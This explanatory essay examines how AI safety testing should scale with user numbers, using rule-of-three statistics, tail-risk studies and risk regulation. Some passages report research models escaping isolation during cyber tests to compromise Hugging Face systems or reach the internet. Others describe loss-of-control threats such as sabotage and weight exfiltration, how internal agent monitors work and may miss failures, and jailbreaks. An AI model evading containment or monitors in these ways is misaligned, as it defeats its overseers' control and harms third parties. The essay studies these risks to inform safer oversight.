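# How safety testing of AI systems should scale with the number and variety of their users

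## What a test on thousands says about use by millions

Safety testers try to find out how an AI system can cause harm, and how often, early enough for its developer to respond. The basic procedure for a chatbot is to collect prompts (the text that a user types), run them through the large language model (LLM) behind the chatbot, and have people or a second model judge the answers. Some prompts are everyday requests, and others are jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

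Pre-release testing is all evaluation done before the public can use the system, including trials by outside testers. Post-release monitoring means finding and measuring failures in real use from logs, user reports and studies.

*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from Claude's developer, Anthropic, contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a released model that might process billions of queries every day. OpenAI's latest figure for ChatGPT's audience, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), is 1.2 billion weekly users. A test of 10,000 prompts would have one prompt for every 120,000 of those users. How much testing should grow with an audience of that size is disputed, and part of the dispute is about what a clean test result means.

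### Reach and user diversity

Reach is the amount of use that a system gets after release. It has three possible units:

- people, which suits harms that build up in one person over months;
- conversations, which suits harms from a single bad answer; and
- actions, meaning steps such as sending an email or running code, which suits systems that act on a user's behalf.

Any safety figure depends heavily on whether it counts messages or conversations. Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*, raised the same question when he asked Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, whether each of 20 prompts in one conversation counts as a query. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a marketing firm's compilation and so a weak source, gives OpenAI's last disclosed total as more than 2.5 billion messages a day. That would be 125 million conversations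 a day at 20 messages each, or about a billion at two or three. The number of users also changes quickly. According to Kantrowitz, ChatGPT went from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in about two months, so a test plan designed for the audience at the start of that period would have been applied to one a fifth larger by the end.

User diversity is how much users differ in language, age, health, skill, purpose and setting. It can grow with the number of users, as it has for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users, and that the fastest relative growth since July 2023 has been in Africa and Asia. Age and purpose are shifting too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose over the past year in almost every country,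 and by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia, while images and other media reached 7.8% of messages worldwide. Both sets of figures cover only individual accounts, and the language and regional counts exclude users under 18. Neither set measures users' health, so the developer's published data has gaps where a safety tester would most like detail.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

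A failure mode is one way a system can go wrong, such as recommending an unsafe dose of a medicine. Its failure rate, p, is the share of conversations in which it occurs. The expected number of failures over N conversations is pN. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about 1,000 times a day if people hold a billion conversations a day.

If each test has probability p of showing the failure, n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester with n clean results can use this to set an upper limit on p, usually the value at which that probability falls to 5%. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p when p is small, np ≈ 3, and the upper limit on p is about 3/n.

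By the rule of three, if n independent tests show no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Medical researchers have relied on this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reading, or considering reporting, that an operation had a complication rate of zero. They credited the formula to Hanley and restricted it to samples above 30.

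If a developer runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would mean up to 300,000 failures a day. A billion is a round number for illustration, though the message counts above make it possible for ChatGPT. The table shows other rates under the same assumptions.

| True failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests show nothing | Expected failures per day at a billion conversations | Clean tests needed to rule the rate out at 95% |
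|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 3,000,000 |

A test of this size is very good at catching common failures but nearly useless for catching the rarer ones in the bottom two rows, which would still affect thousands of people every day.

The 300,000 is an upper bound and should not be read as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet happened, warns that upper 95% bounds adopted out of caution may backfire when used in further predictions or decisions. It recommends expressing what is already known about the risk as a prior probability distribution, then updating it with the test results. But different ways of expressing ignorance give conflicting estimates. After 10,000 clean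 tests, a prior that treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely yields an average estimate of about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 failures a day. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, yields half that. The true number may be zero. A similar problem arises in drug regulation, where regulators' guidance applies the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the result can make such effects look more frequent than they are.

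The 95% standard is also open to argument because it ignores the consequences of a mistake. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a standard from those consequences (red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave). Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from a needless delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before any tests, that the model is unsafe. Clean results multiply those odds by some factor below one, and the release is justified once that factor is 1/(L × O₀) or lower. If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, the factor must fall to 1 in 100. Under the paper's model, this takes at least 915 clean tests for a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. By the paper's account, 915 tests is comfortably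 within existing practice and 92,097 is out of its reach. The number of users affects the rule only through L, because an unsafe release causes a greater loss when more people use the model.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculation needs three conditions, and real tests rarely meet them in full.

The tests must be independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimates a model's failure rates by running the same prompts many times and treating each response as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and acknowledges that correlated responses would make the stated uncertainty too small. Correlation matters most when a tester reaches a large total by repeating a small set of prompts. If the prompt alone determined whether the model failed, running 1,000 prompts ten times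 each would amount to 1,000 tests, not 10,000. The ceiling on the failure rate would then be 3 in 1,000, and the 300,000 failures a day would become 3 million.

Repeating a prompt helps a tester judge how a model responds to that particular prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters an answer), and treated the majority verdict as correct. A single answer matched that verdict for only 92.5% of prompts, and using three answers raised the match to 95%. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may therefore comply with the same request another time. But to estimate the overall rate p, a tester with a fixed budget learns more from new prompts than from repeated ones.

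The test prompts must also come from the same mix of use as the release. Red-teamers choose prompts that are much harder than ordinary ones, so the ceiling that a clean run puts on the rate of harm is probably too high for the harms they had in mind, by an unknown amount. If their prompts leave out some of the users, the ceiling does not apply to those users, and their risk may be higher.

Finally, a failure is counted only if the judge, human or machine, recognises it. If the judge catches only half of the failures, a test shows a failure with probability p/2 and the ceiling doubles to 6/n, which is 600,000 a day in the running example. If the judge catches none, the tests put no ceiling on the failure rate.

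### Why tests miss failures

Testers can miss a failure for four reasons, which are easy to confuse because each produces the same clean result.

The failure may be too rare to appear in the sample, which is the case the table describes. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that seems completely ineffective over thousands of attempts in an evaluation but works after a million in the real world. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the general point that events no one observed during development are likely to become prominent when models are used at scale. Shallow tests can also hide differences between models. Broadwater first ran about 90 safety prompts three times each on several models, which is close to normal benchmark practice, and then sampled the same prompts in greater depth. Models with similar scores in the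 shallow test could have substantially different failure rates in the deeper one. Running more tests is the direct way to find rare failures, but forecasting from the results of a small test may take fewer resources.

Tests can also miss a failure because the testers never sampled the users or uses that trigger it. Suppose a fault spoils one in every 100 conversations in Burmese, and Burmese accounts for one conversation in 1,000. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, which at a billion conversations a day means 10,000 failures daily. A million tests in English would find none of them. The example is invented, but Burmese is among the languages whose share of ChatGPT's users has grown fastest since 2023, according to OpenAI. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as drug-safety practice recognises for age and sex, so small groups need their own samples. If 100 tests in one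 language find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in that language is still 3 in 100, however many tests the developer ran in others.

A third possibility is that nobody was measuring the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool the results of medical studies, advises checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports "no serious adverse effects". The same check applies to AI testing. A test suite that scores answers only for dangerous instructions will pass an answer that encourages a user's delusion, and running ten times as many prompts through the same scoring would not reveal the failure.

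Lastly, some failures develop only over long use. The medical guide's other question about a report of zero events is how many patients the researchers studied and for how long, because a one-week trial cannot find a side effect that takes a year to appear. Most chatbot tests do not follow users over time. Broadwater's method assumes no wear over time and no carry-over from one response to the next. That is reasonable for measuring how often a model breaks a refusal rule, but it leaves out anything that accumulates in the user or in a long exchange. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A person who comes to depend on a chatbot's advice may never receive an answer that a tester would mark as a failure.

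Running more tests of the same kind helps only with failures that were missed because they are rare. A developer who tests 100 times as many prompts can lower the upper bound on the failure rate by a factor of 100, but only for failures that its prompts could trigger, its judges could recognise and a short exchange could contain. Finding other failures requires different tests, with other users, other measures or longer periods, or observation after release.

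### Three views of how testing should scale

People broadly take three views on what to do about this. Some think testing should grow in proportion to the number of users, because the expected number of failures does. Others think the amount of testing should depend on how dangerous the system is, because one that could help someone make a weapon needs thorough tests even if only a few hundred people can use it. A third group thinks no test before release can replace real use, so a developer should open the system to successively larger groups, watch what happens, and use the results to decide each next step. These views are partly compatible, and a developer with enough money and time could follow all three. Their supporters disagree about whether many small harms should weigh as much as one catastrophe, whether small tests can predict rare failures, and whether a varied audience needs more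 tests or different ones. They also disagree about how quickly monitoring finds what testing missed, and whether anyone can still undo the harm by then.

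## The view that testing should grow with the number of people reached

Supporters of testing in proportion to reach care about the total harm a system does, so they want the developer to have stronger evidence of safety before a larger release. Their case draws on risk analysis, epidemiology, research into shared algorithms and the economics of testing.

### A limit on total harm

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues use expected harm to compare the points at which AI companies tighten their safeguards against misuse. For each route to harm, such as a type of cyberattack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt causes. They then subtract the harm people would have done without AI. Their method builds on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which recommended expected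 harm as the measure for misuse.

The same multiplication applies to ordinary failures. Let N be the number of people who use a system in a year, p the share of them it seriously harms, and H the largest number of serious harms a regulator will accept in a year. The expected number of harms is pN, so p can be no greater than H/N. If H is 100, a system with a million users may seriously harm at most 1 in 10,000 of them, and a system with a billion users at most 1 in 10 million. Each time the number of users doubles, the tolerable rate halves, and the number of tests without a serious harm needed to demonstrate that rate roughly doubles.

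Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how heavy use can bring out rare failures. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A system with many users may well receive the same request 10,000 times, which is unlikely for a system with few. But these were small models answering openly harmful requests, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use of a leading chatbot.

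The total number of users can also be the wrong number to multiply by. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies each failure rate by how often users raise the subject. If a model refuses 90% of requests for sexual content and 90% of requests involving violence or extremism, the expected frequency of harmful answers still differs by a factor of about ten, because users raise one subject far more often than the other. According to the paper, harm may also grow faster than the number of failures, since some harms spread through society. H/N is too lenient in those cases.

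*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer's framework under which an assessment of safeguards can consider the scope of a deployment, because a small or private deployment may pose much less risk than a large or public one. Anterola and colleagues include scope as a multiplier in their formula. Public access through an API (an interface that lets outside software use the model) counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and publishing the model's weights for anyone to download can count as more. They describe their values as illustrative, and their evidence is weakest on how much the conditions of release change the harm.

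### Small risks to many people

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In his example of Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, compared with 13.1 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But because mothers under 30 had 78% of all births, they had 51% of the cases, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13% of the cases.

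A specialist system that seriously harms 1 in 1,000 of its 100,000 users each year harms 100 people. A chatbot that seriously harms 1 in a million of its 1.2 billion users each year harms 1,200, although each user's risk is 1,000 times lower.

In a related problem that Rose called the prevention paradox, a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person in it. If a developer with 1.2 billion users halved a risk of 2 in a million, it would prevent 1,200 harms, but no user would notice the difference. The people who would gain from more testing therefore have little reason to demand it, which is an argument for making the developer or a regulator responsible for testing.

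Rose also described a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though its rate of fatal complications was only about 1 in 1,000 a year. Risks of that size can be hard or impossible to detect, so Rose put the burden of proving safety on those who want to give a new preventive treatment to a whole population. This argument is the closest in his paper to the case for testing a product more as it reaches more people, though it applies less directly to a product that people choose for themselves and may benefit from immediately.

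His point about numbers depends on how risk is distributed. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a study of smoking, notes that when many cases of a disease arise in a high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be more efficient. If a chatbot encourages delusions mainly in people who are already ill, a developer would learn more from testing with those users in mind than from testing with a larger sample of all users.

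### One defect for every user

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

Suppose 100 million people use AI systems, and each system has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that harms 1 in 1,000 of its users. The users might divide evenly among 100 systems that fail independently, or they might all use one system.

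| | 100 separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody comes to harm | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of harm to 10,000 people or more | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |

On average, one of the 100 separate systems has a defect, which harms 1,000 people. The shared system usually harms nobody, but a defect in it harms 100,000 people at once.

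A regulator who cared only about the average number of injuries would treat the two cases alike. A regulator who wanted the chance of 10,000 or more injuries to stay below 1 in 10,000 would accept the separate systems as they are but require the developer of the shared one to cut the chance of a defect from 1% to 0.01%. Recent laws in California and New York also address very bad outcomes. According to Anterola and colleagues, these laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage.

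Separate systems may not fail independently, however. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether sharing components makes systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably had this effect on three datasets used in fairness research. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had this effect only sometimes, depending on how it was adapted. Products from different companies may therefore have the same defect if they share a model or data, and counting each product's users separately would understate how many people that defect could reach.

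Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models. But both mainly concern hiring. Hedden and Raghavan note that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Safety failures don't offset each other in this way, because a chatbot that harms one user does not spare another.

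Two of their other points do apply to safety. Separate algorithms are likely to make some of the same errors, since developers tend to train them on overlapping data, which narrows the gap shown in the table. Faults may also be easier to find and remove when everyone uses one algorithm. A developer who finds a defect in a shared system can repair it for every user, which helps if the repair arrives before much harm has built up.

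### Sharing the cost of a test

Many tests cost the same however many people later use the system. A £1 million test costs £1,000 per user if the system has 1,000 users, and less than a tenth of a penny per user if it has 1.2 billion.

Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), similarly weighs the cost of a precaution against the deaths it would prevent. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) values preventing one death at about £1 million. At that value, if the £1 million test leads to a repair that cuts each user's risk of death by one in a million, the expected benefit equals the cost of the test at a million users but is only £1,000 at 1,000 users.

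The saving is smaller if new users bring new languages and uses that need their own tests. A small developer can also share costs by building on a model that another company has already tested, an advantage that Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge. The developer would still have to test whatever it changed.

### Protecting the users of small systems

When N is small, the H/N rule allows a high risk to each user. With the same limit of 100 serious harms a year, a system with 1,000 users could seriously harm one in ten of them a year, which hardly anyone would accept. A user's risk does not depend on how many other people use the system, so it is hard to see why a small company's customers should have less protection than a large one's.

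Risk regulators limit two kinds of risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines individual risk as the yearly probability that a single person dies, and says societal risk concerns the probability of an event that kills many people. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) bases its limits on individual risk on the principle that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. HSE suggests a maximum risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regards a risk of 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable, and expects those responsible for risks in between to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable.

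A rule for AI could combine the two by capping p at the lower of an individual limit, r, and H/N. If r is 1 in 10,000 (HSE's figure for deaths) and H is still 100, the two limits are equal at a million users. Below a million, r is stricter and the number of users makes no difference. At a billion users, H/N is 1,000 times stricter than r. Users of small systems would keep a minimum level of protection, and users of very large systems would get more because the regulator would also be limiting total harm.

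HSE follows a similar pattern. If good practice calls for a guard on a dangerous machine, HSE expects one however briefly anyone uses the machine. When it advises on new housing near chemical plants, it opposes most significant developments where the individual risk of death is above 10 in a million a year, and raises no safety objection where the risk is below 1 in a million. In between, it considers how many people would be exposed, for how long, and how vulnerable they are.

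### What two limits leave unresolved

HSE's numerical limit on societal risk covers single events. Under this limit, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The limit could apply to a shared defect that killed many people at once, but it does not fit a chatbot that gives fatal advice to 50 people in separate conversations over a year. HSE accepts that many small risks can add up to an unacceptable total, but it gives no figure for that total and judges it by the public and political response to events such as railway disasters. HSE based the 50-death limit on industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, and warns that it may not be valid for very different kinds of risk.

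H has no agreed value either. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and jurisdictions. AI developers rarely give a figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the industry mostly defines acceptable risk through capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards), without stating how likely or severe the harm may be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found no developer that explicitly set a quantitative limit of this kind.

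A regulator would also have to decide what H applies to. If it applied to each system, a company could split a system with a billion users into ten systems with 100 million each. The permitted failure rate would rise tenfold, although the same people would be using the same software. HSE avoids this by assessing all the units that one company controls on a site as a single activity. For AI, a regulator might count together all products built on the same model, but results on foundation models are mixed, so it is unclear how far those products share their failures.

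A more basic objection is that perhaps H should grow with reach, because benefits do too. HSE observes that electricity kills a number of people every year but saves many more. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* explains that American aviation regulators allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, so the standard permits twice as many catastrophes if people fly twice as much. Maritime regulators have gone further and developed a target ratio of benefit to risk. If a regulator let H double whenever the number of users doubled, H/N would never change, and a system with many users would not have to be safer per user than one with few.

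The cost-sharing argument still holds despite this objection because it does not depend on a fixed H. A test that costs the same at any scale prevents more harm per dollar when more people use the system. Developers of widely used systems therefore have good reason to test more, even if nobody holds them to a lower failure rate.

For some dangers, though, the number of users is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The volume in Anterola and colleagues' misuse formula is the number of attempted attacks, which millions of law-abiding users do not increase. For AI that automates AI research, they base their threshold on whether a model speeds up AI progress rather than on expected harm. A system that only a company's own staff can use could speed up AI progress.

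## The view that testing should follow the danger, whatever the reach

An AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company that built it uses it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, argued in January 2025 that developers' safety policies focused too much on testing just before public release. If METR is right, the number of eventual users and the release date are poor guides to how much testing the most dangerous models need and when they need it.

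### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful model can also endanger the public while its developer is only storing it or using it internally. Other industries test products before selling them, with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests come early enough because the main risk is to the customer. METR accepts that the same timing would suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption.

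One danger is that someone could steal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it without the developer's safeguards. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but METR points out that the weights could still be stolen while the company holds them without strong security.

Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons, and testing it after they have started using it does nothing to stop them.

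METR's remaining concern is loss of control. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step direction) might pursue goals nobody intended. It could sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training.

METR compares such models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before anyone uses the results. It wants developers to forecast what their next model will be able to do, and to avoid building one that their safeguards could not handle. It says they should test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, if not sooner. METR also asks them to secure the weights, monitor internal use, publish their rules for these decisions and protect whistleblowers.

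METR recommends these measures "instead of more pre-deployment testing", but takes a more moderate position in its footnotes. There it says that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons, and that developers should not stop doing it. METR complains that the other measures get much less attention.

### When one misuser is enough

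METR's argument is mainly about timing. A separate argument about quantity applies to dangers so great that one malicious user could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose a share q of users intends to cause one. If users are independent, the chance that none of N users intends this is (1 − q)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. The middle column of the table gives this chance when q is 1 in 100,000, an illustrative figure. The last column adds the assumption that 1 in 1,000 of these misusers succeeds.

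| Users | Chance of at least one misuser | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 99.995% | 1% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |
| 1.2 billion | almost 100% | 99.999% |

When a system grows from 10,000 users to a million, it becomes almost certain that at least one of them is a misuser. Further growth can raise that probability by no more than 0.005 percentage points. If any misuser would succeed, and one success would do most of the possible damage, a system with a million users is about as dangerous as one with a billion. A regulator who sets the number of tests by the loss from an unsafe release, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes, would ask for roughly the same number for both, but for many more if the possible catastrophe were a pandemic rather than a power cut.

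The formula may also understate the risk from a small public release. People who want to do harm have a reason to seek out a dangerous system, so they could be over-represented among its first 10,000 users. A developer can lower q by vetting users before giving them access. The formula leaves out people who steal the system, because they do not need an account.

However, the last column shows that the argument depends on how easily misusers succeed. If only 1 in 1,000 succeeds, growth from a million users to 1.2 billion raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to near certainty. To hold that chance at 1%, a developer with a million users could let safeguards fail against 1 in 1,000 misusers, but a developer with 1.2 billion users could let them fail against only 1 in 1.2 million.

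Reach therefore matters when testing a model's safeguards, but not when testing whether it has a dangerous ability. Whether a model can design a pathogen, for example, doesn't depend on whether it will have a thousand users or a billion. As the audience grows, though, testers need stronger evidence that the safeguards around that ability are good enough, for the same reason that the tolerable failure rate falls in the H/N rule.

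The argument is also weaker for crimes that people can repeat. A second engineered pandemic might add little to the damage from the first, but 12,000 fraudsters would probably do far more harm than ten.

### Incidents before release in 2026

When METR published its post, loss of control before release was largely a prediction. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target the company.

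The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release. A rule requiring tests only before public release would not have applied to it.

In September, another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet during training. The same site reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but that the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face incident, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that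 showed a loss of control.

These cases support METR's warning about agents with unintended goals, but they are not evidence about theft or misuse by staff. The damage was also far smaller than the catastrophes that motivate the danger-based view.

The July incident is a problem for the view that a dangerous model simply needs more tests, because it happened during a test. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure the full cyber risk. Testing a dangerous model means running it, so extra tests add risk unless the developer can contain the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In August the company still had a significant number of training and evaluation jobs on hold because the systems they ran on did not yet meet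 its new security requirements.

### Protections that begin in training

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so this requirement does not depend on the model's reach.

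Such a rule works only if the developer recognises the danger in time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have Critical cyber abilities, and it began to monitor all uses of Astra that involved tools. The Hugging Face incident had happened by then. Until that summer, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most risky, and had left some runs that involved tools unmonitored.

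This view is somewhat circular, because a developer has to test a model to learn how much testing it needs. Forecasts can help, as METR suggests, but a cautious developer would still give every new model a basic set of tests for dangerous abilities, even models it expects to be harmless. It would also have to repeat the tests during training, which becomes harder as development speeds up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a model could gain twice as much ability between two scheduled tests as it would have a year earlier.

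OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, ties protections to a model's stage: research, use by employees, or release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet trust training alone to prevent harm. It trains its most capable models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out to find weaknesses. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

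Employees then use the model outside this isolation, with access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before they do, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. It also adds the same filters against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version has.

As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI gives three reasons for having the strictest controls at the research stage, when a model has the fewest users. The model has not yet finished its safety training or review. Researchers may also run it on a larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

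In practice, OpenAI considers both danger and reach when it tests. At the last stage, before a public release, it runs more safety tests because the number and variety of users, tasks and settings are about to grow all at once, and some of the new users will try to make the model do harm. It reserves outside testing for its most capable models.

OpenAI now wants to go further at the training stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in such fields.

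Outsiders have also begun to examine models at these earlier stages, as METR had recommended. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to some unreleased models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the AI commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that they will not get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

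### Mild harms to many people

A developer that bases its testing only on how dangerous a model is may miss less serious harms that affect many people. Suppose a chatbot has no dangerous skill in biology or hacking, but each year its advice makes 1 in 10,000 users ill for a day. With 1.2 billion users, it would cause 120,000 days of illness a year. Testers looking only for the worst thing the model could do would have no reason to look for this fault.

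Even when the harm is death, the worst possible event does not always have the largest expected loss. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and its advice kills 1 in 100 million of them a year, 12 people will die each year. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people means one expected death a year. A regulator would have to give each death in the accident more than 12 times as much weight to prioritize the accident. If an accident with the same probability could kill a million people, the expected deaths would be 1,000 a year and no extra weight would be needed. The case for making testing follow the danger is therefore strongest for the largest catastrophes, but their probabilities are also the hardest to estimate.

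METR's position can accommodate this objection, since METR grants in its post that testing before release is appropriate for harms from mass adoption. A developer could test for dangerous abilities more or less thoroughly according to the danger, and for everyday faults according to reach. The two kinds of testing would still compete for the same staff and computing power.

### Reach inside a company

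A model with no outside users can still be used very heavily. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. At any one time in August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, and its monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about 1 in 47,000.

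This system has at most a few thousand users, but its reach is enormous if reach is counted in actions, and the arithmetic of rare failures then applies to it as it does to a public chatbot. To show with 95% confidence that the agents' billion actions a month would include no more than one harmful action on average, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, by the rule of three. That is about as many actions as the agents take in three months.

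No developer could do that much testing in advance, which is a good reason to monitor the agents as they work. Anthropic says that a monitor checks all of its agents' actions before they take effect. As use grows, the work of a single test is spread over more users, but monitoring takes no less computing power per action. OpenAI says its own system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

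The number of blocked actions is also an imperfect measure of how often the agents misbehave, because some of those actions may have been harmless and the monitor may have missed harmful ones. A second system at Anthropic reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, of which about 50 reach a person. Safety therefore depends heavily on how well the automated reviewers work.

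Actions also differ in risk. An agent that corrects a spelling mistake can do less damage than one that can change the code for training the next model, so counting actions would give too much weight to routine work. And 30,000 agents that run on the same model may share its defects, just as all the users of one system may be exposed to the same defects. If an unusual instruction or a fault in training led one agent to evade its controls, many others might do so at the same time, and testing agents one at a time could miss what they would do together.

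## The view that a release should grow in stages under watch

Some people who favour releasing a system in stages mainly want its reach to grow no faster than the evidence that it is safe. Others stress that some failures will never show up in tests and want developers and governments to put more of their effort into monitoring real use.

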